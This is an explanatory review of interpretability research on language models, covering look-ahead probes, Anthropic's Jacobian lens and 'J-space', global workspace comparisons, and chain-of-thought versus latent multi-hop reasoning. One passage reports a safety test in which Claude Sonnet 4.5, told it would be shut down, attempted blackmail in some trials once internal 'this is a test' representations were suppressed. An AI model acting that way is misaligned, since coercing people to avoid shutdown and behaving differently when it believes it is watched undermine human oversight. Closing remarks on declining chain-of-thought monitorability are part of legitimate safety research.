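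Stories allow a broader kind of look-ahead. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 stories by four models and sorted the main events by whether each changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes could predict the types of at least the next four events better than chance. But beyond the next event, they had no clear advantage over predictors that saw only the text so far. A model's activations may therefore contain information about distant events simply because the story makes some developments more likely than others.

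The table gives the strongest grade of evidence that each measurement provides.

| Source | What comes later | Main result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | A noun after "a" or "an" | Largest model chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time; edits changed the choice | Backward planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A rhyme in the next line | Edits produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, but didn't make the line suit it better | Forward planning |
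| Ma and Rui | A token eight steps ahead in general text | Probes no better than token frequency | None |
| Ma and Rui | A rhyme about eight tokens ahead | Edits at the line break worked up to 63% of the time in one model | Forward planning in that model |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | An unused correct path | 7.6 or 1.45 times as much information as about a decoy | Readable information only |
| Yan and colleagues | A number eight tokens ahead | Nearly 80% or 100% of variation explained late in the list | Readable information only |

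### How training produces these features

In 2024, Wu, Morris and Levine compared two explanations for why networks trained to predict the next token contain information about later ones. One is pre-caching, in which the network prepares information because later positions will need it. The other is "breadcrumbs", in which the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later.

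They proposed separating the two with myopic training, which blocks pre-caching. Later positions can still read the earlier ones through attention, but training no longer adjusts the computation at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones.

Rofin and colleagues trained small networks on children's stories, some with myopic training and some with normal training. The average loss was 3.29 for the myopic networks and 2.53 for the normal ones, so the normal networks typically gave the correct token about twice as much probability. Yet probes recovered parts of speech and other grammatical features about equally well from both. Pre-caching seems to matter for producing coherent stories but not for learning simple grammar.

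Othello networks show a similar division. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so training on next-move prediction doesn't directly reward the network for representing them. Rofin and colleagues found that probes read these squares less accurately than the others. The network still learned something about them through pre-caching and because it uses the same weights at every position. This helps explain why the network has an internal board that is more accurate for some squares than for others.

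For Gemma 2, a larger language model, they estimated whether each feature mainly affects the next token or later ones. They deleted the feature at position $i$ and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed for each token after it. If $d_j$ is the change for the token at position $j$, the ratio is

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature that changes the next prediction by 2 units and later predictions by a total of 10 has $Q = 5$. A high $Q$ suggests pre-caching. Features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both very high and very low $Q$.

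Rofin and colleagues then trained a simple predictor to identify tokens up to five steps ahead from the same activations. It relied more on features that mainly affect the next token than on features with a high $Q$. This supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for look-ahead in general text. Much of the information a probe can extract about later tokens may be a by-product of predicting the next one.

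Pre-caching can occur without planning. A network can store a summary for later positions, such as which tokens have followed "A", without choosing any word to suit a later one. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on networks to plan. If a network fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the network can then easily predict "accountant". A model that trains on its own writing has to continue from its bad choices, which may create more pressure to plan.

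### Other explanations for a readable future

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, separates three questions about a future that researchers can read from a network: whether the activations contain information about it, whether the network actively worked it out, and whether it affects what the network does. A successful probe leaves several explanations open:

- The activations describe the present situation, such as the links in a graph, and this is enough to recover the future.
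- The network learned a prediction in training and is recalling it.
- The network is working out the consequences of an action as it runs.
- The probe has learned to do some of the working out itself.

More than one of these can be true at once. Sion proposes four comparisons to help distinguish them. The first tests whether the probe's reading changes when only the future in question is changed. The second compares the probe with simpler predictors that use only the prompt, the model's choice or the list of possible answers. The third varies how much search the problem requires and tests whether there are corresponding changes inside the network. The fourth tests whether editing the representation changes the model's choice as predicted.

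Sion's own experiments show how easily a probe can mislead. Gemma-4-31B chose between two branches of a graph, and the experiments tested whether a probe could identify a node on the branch the model didn't choose. A trial counted as a success only if the probe was right in both versions of a puzzle. The probe succeeded 2.0% of the time, slightly below the 2.8% expected from guessing, while a predictor that used simple features of the text and the model's choice succeeded 19.5% of the time.

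This failure was weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe couldn't even identify nodes that the prompt directly linked to the chosen action. A better probe reached about 69% accuracy, but a shortcut reached 82%. Only two nodes were possible at that depth, so a predictor could identify the one on the chosen branch and pick the other.

Sion therefore built pairs of puzzles that differed in which of two nodes continued the unchosen branch. Gemma's choice and its representations of the two nodes were identical in both puzzles. A predictor that used only this information would give the same answer for both puzzles, so its accuracy couldn't average more than 50%. The probe could also use Gemma's state just before it answered, but it was right only 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with chance. For the branch that Gemma chose, the probe was right 75.6% of the time.

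The negative result applies to one model and one kind of probe, so it doesn't contradict the evidence of branch awareness in small networks. But it suggests reading that evidence more cautiously, because the small networks may have marked every node that leads to the goal without comparing the two correct paths. An experimenter could test this by weakening the representation of the path a network is about to write. If the network holds the other path as an alternative, it should switch to that path rather than make a mistake.

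## Silent reasoning inside the network

To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a network has to identify the animal as a spider and then retrieve the number of legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the network takes this intermediate step, some internal state should represent a spider, and changing that state should change the answer.

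In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported many tests of this kind, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found a small set of representations that the model can hold, reuse and report, as deliberate thought requires. The model does this much more reliably for some concepts than for others.

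### The Jacobian lens

The main tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. Suppose we nudge the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the network's final vector at that position and at every later one. If the nudge is small enough, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The lens is the average of these matrices:

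$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; t,\; s \ge t}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $L$ is the last layer. The average covers the position $t$ of the nudge, the position $s$ of its effect and 1,000 stretches of text, each 128 tokens long. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and turn the result into token probabilities, as the network does with its own final vector:

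$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores, and "norm" is a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of words.

Averaging over many texts separates what a state represents from how the network uses it in a particular text. A nudge towards "spider" makes "eight" more likely in a quiz about legs, but might make "dusty" more likely in a story about an old attic. Effects like these vary from text to text, so they largely average out, leaving the general tendency to say "spider" when there is an occasion to.

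Two older tools lack this step. The logit lens applies $W_U$ directly to the intermediate activation, as if it were already the final vector. This works fairly well in late layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and it tends to skip to the answer. In one question, the model had to identify the planet Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed, while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. (The study numbers layers from 0 to 100, so layer 38 is 38% of the way through.)

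Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked on Othello-GPT, explains how a tuned lens differs from the Jacobian in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of three responses that Anthropic invited. A tuned lens learns correlations, including those with everything the network usually later infers from a concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further reasoning.

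The average is also a simplification. The real Jacobian varies with the prompt and the positions, as *Trying to grok Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, so a single matrix per layer can't be exact for any particular text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages within each cluster.

### The J-space

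At each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of points that a few of these vectors can produce when added together in positive amounts:

$$\left\{\sum_i a_i v_i \;:\; a_i \ge 0,\ \text{at most } k \text{ of the } a_i \text{ are nonzero}\right\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for token $i$, and $k$ is usually no more than 25, roughly the number of vectors that are meaningfully active at once. The limit is essential because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so without it, combinations of the vectors could reproduce almost any activation. The limit also means that the J-space isn't a flat subspace, since the sum of two points in it may need 50 vectors. The J-space exists at every layer, though its contents are mostly meaningless in the first third. Barez and colleagues incorrectly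 describe it as a range of layers.

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set. It explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in the activations than the same number of random directions could. Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping, such as a feature that marks the first digit of a page range in a citation.

The researchers can also use the vectors to exchange one concept for another. If an activation $h$ contains "spider" with strength $c_s$ and "ant" with strength $c_a$, they replace it with

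$$h' = h + (c_a - c_s)\,v_s + (c_s - c_a)\,v_a$$

If the spider vector has a strength of 5 and the ant vector a strength of 1, this subtracts four units of the spider vector, adds four units of the ant vector and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In the simplest test, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and Claude said "Soccer". When the researchers replaced soccer with rugby inside the network, Claude said "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps reliably moved the new item towards the top of the model's predictions. This is partly true by construction, since the lens picks out directions that affect what the model says.

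In a second, less direct test, the researchers inserted a concept such as "lightning" while Claude read a message saying that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. Claude named the concept in most trials, but only at the point in its reply where it reported what it had detected, so the vector didn't simply force the word out at the first opportunity. The test doesn't settle whether such a report counts as self-monitoring.

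Claude could also hold a concept while writing about something else. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying.

This demonstrates only limited control. The target almost never appeared in the lens when the prompt didn't mention it, but only naming it worked nearly as well as asking Claude to concentrate on it. Telling Claude not to think about the target had little effect, while calling it irrelevant to the task made it appear much less than a bare mention did. Some of what looks like deliberate concentration is therefore probably priming, though the effect of calling the target irrelevant is harder to explain by priming.

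### Intermediate steps

In the sentence about webs, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. This is much stronger evidence than the soccer result, because the word they swapped was not the answer itself. The answer also changed in the direction they had predicted.

They repeated the test on 50 questions that required one unspoken step. A swap made the predicted new answer the model's first choice 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

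The network seems to represent the spider and use it before it computes the number. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at a depth about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the spider swap instead changed the answer directly, because the spider vector already contained some of "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space component has a special role or whether any representation of a concept would work as well. They built representations without the lens by averaging activations from texts about each concept. They then split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variation in the naming test and about 10–15% in the reasoning test. The last column shows the results of swapping the remainder while holding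 the relevant J-space contents at their original values.

| Test | J-lens vectors swapped | J-space component swapped | Remainder swapped | Remainder swapped, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item (new item among the top five predictions) | 88% | 59% | 5% | No effect |
| Question with one unspoken step (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The remainder is much larger but has less effect, and most of that effect disappears when it can't pass through the J-space. So in these tasks the network reasons mostly with the small component.

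Longer calculations take up more layers. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Opus 4.5, the lens showed 21 reaching the top of the ranking first, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. Separate patching experiments found that the intermediate values affected the answer at the same depths.

A result that the network can reuse should work in many calculations. To test this, the researchers replaced France with China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. With the same edit each time, the model gave China's capital, language and continent, although the edit didn't specify which question it was answering.

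The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At the original strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words, so the experiment shows flexible reuse for countries but not for concepts in general. The swap tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active in the lens. The network may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the vectors for words like "three".

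### What continues without the J-space

In one swap, the researchers replaced Spanish with French in Claude's activations and then asked about a Spanish passage. Claude said the passage was in French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta" when asked for the currency used before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The pattern held across eight passages.

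*J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, interprets this as two routes for using the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for explicit reports and flexible reasoning. The swap disrupts only the second. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about as often in all the tasks, including those where the swap changed nothing, so seeing a concept in the lens is not enough to show that the model is using it. For this reason, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which applies the lens to another model, Olmo 3 7B, treats the lens's readings only as descriptions.

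Information about line length entered the J-space only when a task called for it. While Claude counted characters to wrap text at a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. But when the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. So the J-space can carry numbers in some tasks, despite the failures with number words.

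The researchers also tried removing the J-space's contents altogether. At each position, they deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of layers, sparing any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Under the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. The effect on other tasks varied:

- Scores barely changed for multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, picking the odd one out and finding an answer within a passage.
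- Scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 for analogies, summaries, translation, open trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher.
- Maths word problems survived much better when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between automatic processing and flexible reasoning. But recalling a single trivia fact doesn't seem to need much reasoning, and many multiple-choice knowledge questions do. Most of the tasks the model could still do supply the possible answers or the text that contains them, while the others require it to come up with content. The lens also picks out words the model may say several tokens later, so deleting its vectors could partly damage the model's writing rather than its reasoning.

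The researchers also suggest defining a language model's "automatic" tasks as those that don't depend on the J-space. Under that definition, it would be circular to cite the ablations as evidence that automatic tasks don't need the J-space. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet predict which tasks will need it. The Spanish and line-length experiments aren't circular in this way, because they compare different uses of the same information.

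### Is there an internal controller?

The J-space could act as part of a controller inside a single forward pass, before the sampler draws a token. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens shows mostly noise until about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, it shows concepts related to the task, which often persist across many tokens. In the last few layers, it shows the next token instead, as it did with "edly". The model therefore seems to represent what it is working on in its middle layers and what it is about to write in its last few.

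The network also settles on one interpretation of its input near the start of the middle range. The researchers gave it sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by an artificial blend of two countries' token vectors:

$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

In early layers, the activation changed smoothly as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to the activation for one country and then switched sharply to the activation for the other. The measurement didn't depend on the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at this depth. But the network was only resolving an ambiguous input, which doesn't require it to compare possible actions.

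A game with two options came closer to that. Claude saw a history of choices ending in A and learned that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to repeat its choice or switch, answering with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one, although the prompt mentioned both strategies. When the researchers swapped the two strategies, Claude's choice flipped in both versions. The network had therefore represented a policy and derived the letter from it. Nanda found this example particularly convincing, though the study gives no success rate across a larger set of such games.

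The J-space can also help to block a word. The researchers wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. They used 63 items on which Claude normally did both tasks well.

Deleting the vector for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made Claude less likely to say the word, whether the task was to name France or to avoid naming it. After the same deletion in layers 38 to 54, Claude could still name France when asked to, but it failed to avoid the word about five times as often. Deleting another country's vector had a much smaller effect. So the early representation seems to help the network rule France out, while the word can reach the output by another route. This is good evidence of control, though the failure rate started low because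 the researchers had selected items that Claude normally got right.

A safety test shows how a silent judgement might affect a larger decision. Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As the model read, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". Without intervention, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. When the researchers deleted vectors for words associated with tests and fiction, it did so in 13 of 180. The share of trials in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

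Nanda points out that deleting those vectors also makes the model less likely to write words like "test", and what it writes affects everything it writes afterwards. The change could therefore have come through the written reasoning rather than a silent judgement. The blackmail result is weaker evidence of an internal controller than the single-letter game, where Claude had no room to reason in writing.

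None of these experiments identifies a separate component that makes the decisions. The J-space contains results that steer later processing, but something also has to determine which results enter it. Gurnee and colleagues showed that the task affects this, but they haven't found the mechanism. For example, a question about line length brings the count into the J-space. The evidence favors control spread across the network's ordinary layers over a distinct controller that inspects a list of candidates.

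### The comparison with the brain's workspace

The study takes its title from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. A shared workspace takes in a small amount of information at a time and broadcasts it to all the processors. The person can then report it, reason with it and use it to guide action.

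Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory's account of how neurons do this, call the finding "a landmark in consciousness research" in one of the invited commentaries. They see close parallels with the theory in the J-space's small size, its connection with report, its use in many tasks and its limited role in routine ones.

They also describe important differences. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, but information passes through a transformer's layers in only one direction. They think the model may partly make up for this by carrying out successive steps in successive layers and by feeding each written token into the next pass. The J-space also uses the same units as everything else in the network, whereas the theory predicts dedicated cells in the brain.

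Capacity is harder to compare because several J-lens vectors can belong to one idea. About 25 vectors are active at once, while estimates for human working memory are typically three or four items. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words were all animals, it showed nearly the whole category, including animals that hadn't yet appeared in the list.

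A third commentary, from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, separates three claims that the word "workspace" can run together:

- Privileged set: some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- Privileged stream: these representations also form a unified whole, for example because they share mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
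- Full workspace: the stream also works as the theory describes, connecting specialised modules and broadcasting the same information to all of them.

Butlin and colleagues find strong support for the first claim and suggestive but inconclusive evidence for the second. For instance, the representations useful for arithmetic and for fiction could affect the output through separate mechanisms. Nobody has shown, as the third claim requires, that the rest of the network consists of separate modules. Butlin and colleagues don't object to the term "global workspace", but they distinguish this version from the traditional one.

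The best evidence for a unified stream is that the network broadcasts J-space contents unusually widely. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Some attention heads specialise in passing these vectors between positions. When the researchers disabled the top 1% of such heads, Claude's rate of reporting inserted concepts fell from 54% to 9%.

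However, Butlin and colleagues note that we should expect a lens designed to find directions with large effects on future words to find influential ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports that Ostrow and coworkers showed the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across contexts. This makes the amplification less surprising, but it doesn't explain the attention-head result as easily, because disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers left Claude's reports intact.

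The neuroscientist Erik Hoel is more critical, arguing in *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* that the researchers made the theory fit by dropping most of its requirements and keeping those that naturally accompany reportability. This is a reasonable objection to the name but a weaker one to the experiments, because reportability doesn't guarantee that swapping Spanish for French will change an inference about currency while leaving the writing in Spanish.

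Hoel also notes that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that the researchers drew the boundaries between layers after seeing the results. They acknowledge the overlap with the logit lens, and that they drew the boundary near the output after seeing the results. If an older tool finds much of the same structure, the Jacobian lens is less of an advance, but the structure is also less likely to be an artefact of one method.

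The commentators disagree about what this implies for consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something is the same thing as having it enter a global workspace. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain whether there is anything it is like to be Claude, even if it has such a workspace.

### Replications

Nanda and two coworkers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights, using only 25 texts to build the lens. Nanda reports that the core claims held up, but swaps had a weak effect in the naming test, and instructions to hold something in mind had a moderate effect. Tests involving translation and misspelled words worked, while those involving poetry and arithmetic failed. The bands of layers were less distinct than in Claude.

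On questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. In Claude, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, which suggested that the model first works out the intermediate concept and then uses it. The Qwen result doesn't show this. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris have closely related vectors. Differences in ability between the models or mistakes in the replication could also explain the failures elsewhere. For now, the replication is better evidence that Qwen has internal concepts the lens can read than that it reasons with them in several steps.

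Other researchers have found the same broad organisation in models that process images as well as text. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compares J-lens vectors across the layers of several such models and, in the Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-VL2 families, finds regions resembling the early, middle and late bands. This supports dividing the layers into bands, but similar geometry alone doesn't show that the middle layers do the same work.

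### Concepts without a word of their own

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept whose name takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears only as the fragment "phot", and "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. Barez and colleagues point out that a fragment such as "photo" could stand for photoperiodism or some other word. A concept with no short name may not appear at all, so its absence from the lens is weak evidence that the model isn't using it.

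Some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary stand for whole phrases. Nanda's group found that tokens meaning "what does this mean" tended to appear in the model's activations when it read ambiguous sentences. When they steered the activations away from these tokens, Qwen more often missed the point. It normally recognised "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but after the edit it listed the health benefits of eggs. The tokens may represent an operation the network is about to carry out, though the results are preliminary and such edits can also damage a model in other ways.

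Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limitation with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before that word, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at that point. With these averages, they could replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations during a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, which changed the model's answer from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

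The lens also lists concepts without showing the relations between them, and longer names wouldn't fix this. In the restaurant story, a model has to represent that Carla filled the cup with coffee and Bob filled the bottle with beer. A list containing "Carla", "Bob", "coffee" and "beer" could look the same if Carla had poured the beer and Bob the coffee.

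## Reasoning written out on the page

Researchers call written intermediate steps a chain of thought, and these steps are a clear case of deliberate thought. When a model writes "Carla filled the cup with coffee", it records a relation that a list of active concepts can't express, and every later pass through the network can use it. Writing also allows calculations that need more sequential steps than the network has layers.

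### Why the loop adds steps

Within a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If we count a layer as one step, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another equals the number of layers, $L$. When the model writes a token, that token enters the next pass at the first layer and the count starts again. After $T$ written tokens, the longest possible chain is

$$L(T+1)$$

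A network with 80 layers can do at most 80 steps in a row without writing, but 8,080 if it first writes 100 tokens.

The limit matters only when steps depend on the results of earlier steps. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. If Ann and Ben swap rooms and then Ben and Cal swap, Ann ends up in room 2, Ben in 3 and Cal in 1. If Ben and Cal swap first, Ann ends up in room 3, Ben in 1 and Cal in 2. So a network can't work out who is where just by counting how often each pair swapped. But if it writes down the arrangement after every swap, it only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest arrangement.

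Li, Guo and Andreas found that a network can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps, but with this method a fixed number of layers can handle only a limited number of swaps. In theory, another method can track three objects through any number of swaps with a fixed number of layers, but no method can do this for five objects if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, is true.

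Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much different amounts of writing add. Let $\mathrm{CoT}(t)$ be the problems that some transformer can solve with $t$ written tokens, and $\mathrm{TIME}(t)$ those that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can solve in about $t$ steps. For an input of length $n$,

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

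where the tilde means that we ignore logarithmic factors. The left side means that a transformer can imitate the machine by writing one token per step. If $t$ grows in proportion to $n$, the transformer can track any number of swaps, or solve any other problem that involves moving among a fixed set of states. If $t$ can be any polynomial in $n$, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

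Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* why writing adds little if the number of written tokens, $t$, grows only with the logarithm of the input length, $n$. There are then so few possible texts that a parallel computer could try them all at once and keep the consistent one. For example, ten yes-or-no tokens can form only 1,024 texts.

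Li, Liu and colleagues also give a proof that shows how writing helps. They break a calculation into basic logical operations, such as "and" and "not", and have the transformer write the result of one operation per token. For each new token, attention fetches the earlier results that the operation uses, and the MLP computes the new result.

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the usual architecture. Still, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers that don't write intermediate steps place them within $\mathsf{TC}^0$, while transformers that can write any number of intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine.

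Li, Liu and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. The transformers solved the task well when they wrote out each partial result.

The partial results helped largely because the networks could use each one in the next step. To check whether the results simply gave the networks more to learn from, the researchers trained other networks to output the same results without feeding them back in as input. These networks did much worse.

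### A thousand room swaps

In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) gave current models a full-sized version of the room puzzle. Each document placed five people in five rooms and listed up to 1,000 swaps, and the models had to say where everyone ended up. They could reason in writing but couldn't run code.

With 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and four other models solved none. Sonnet typically wrote about 3,100 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,000 for 300 and 27,700 for 1,000, or roughly 30 tokens per swap at every length. In theory, a model that works through the list should show this kind of growth. Nemotron-3-Ultra, one of the four models that solved none, reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every 1,000-swap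 document without giving an answer.

Lee then had seven models list the swaps, 50 lines at a time, while an ordinary program applied them. All seven got every document right, including the four that had solved none by reasoning. They could read each swap correctly, so their difficulty was in combining so many. The test was small, though, with only five documents per length, and a simple text-matching program could also read the swaps.

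A second experiment shows that the depth limit doesn't explain every failure. Lee asked Qwen3.8-27B for the result of two rearrangements of five items. It was right in 3 of 100 cases without written steps and in 96 of 100 with them. Two rearrangements take only one round of combining, so the model can't have run out of layers. Without written steps, it usually repeated the latest rearrangement as its answer. Much smaller networks can combine 100 rearrangements in one pass after training on the task, so Qwen probably never learned to do this without writing out the steps.

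When the model wrote out its reasoning, it got all the cases with 8, 16 or 32 rearrangements right, using about 240 tokens for each one. With 256 rearrangements, it tracked the whole sequence correctly in only one of four cases.

### Answering without writing anything

Most questions don't involve hundreds of steps, so it also matters how many steps a model can do without writing them out. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt built questions from unrelated facts and made models answer immediately. A two-step example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A three-step example is to name the flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union matches Pushkin's age at death. Greenblatt chose facts that would be hard to guess or to have memorised together.

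GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right and 3.9% of the three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%, and Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. All the models were at or near chance on four-step questions. Newer models weren't always better, since Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4. But Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing.

The Gemini and Opus 4 figures come from prompts with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Filler is part of the input, so the network processes it in the same pass as the question and never feeds its own results back into the first layer. The number of layers therefore still limits the longest chain of steps, but filler adds more positions where the network can work in parallel.

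The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because nobody outside Google could switch the model's reasoning off. Instead, Greenblatt started the answer for the model and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning could have gone undetected, and Greenblatt estimates a bit under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated the scores.

Other tests suggest that the hard part is recalling facts one after another:

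- Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of questions right when it had to recall two numbers and add them. The two facts don't depend on each other, so the model can look them up at the same time.
- When it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, it got only 7.3% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 36%.
- When the prompt contained tables of all the relevant facts and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 was perfect with two and three steps and got more than 75% right with four.

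The last result means the network has enough layers for four lookups in a row. A network may retrieve learned facts only in certain layers, so the first answer sometimes arrives too late for the second lookup.

A model's ability to combine facts without writing out its reasoning also depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but could succeed when one of the facts was real. A poor score on newly taught facts may therefore underestimate how well a model can combine facts it learned in pretraining.

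Models have continued to get better at reasoning without writing it out. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

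### Do the written steps do the work?

A model could reach an answer before it writes any reasoning, and then write reasoning that leads to that answer. Models are more accurate when they write out their reasoning, which is evidence against this, but the gain could come from the extra tokens rather than their content.

In 2022, Jason Wei and coworkers tested this by prompting a model to write only dots in place of the steps, about as many as the tokens it would have needed to solve the problem. It did no better than when it answered immediately. Li and colleagues point out that the theory predicts this, because a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer. However, Greenblatt found that meaningless filler tokens now help the most capable models a good deal. Even so, Gemini still got 40% of the two-step questions wrong with filler, and filler didn't make four-step questions feasible.

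Li and colleagues also mention studies in which worked examples in the prompt improved performance even when their steps were wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the examples may only have prompted the model to write out its own steps, which could still have been correct and necessary.

Another approach is to check when the answer can first be read from the network's activations. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (ICML 2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues trained probes on the activations of two models while the models reasoned through 12 kinds of task. The models were Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that the researchers had trained on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

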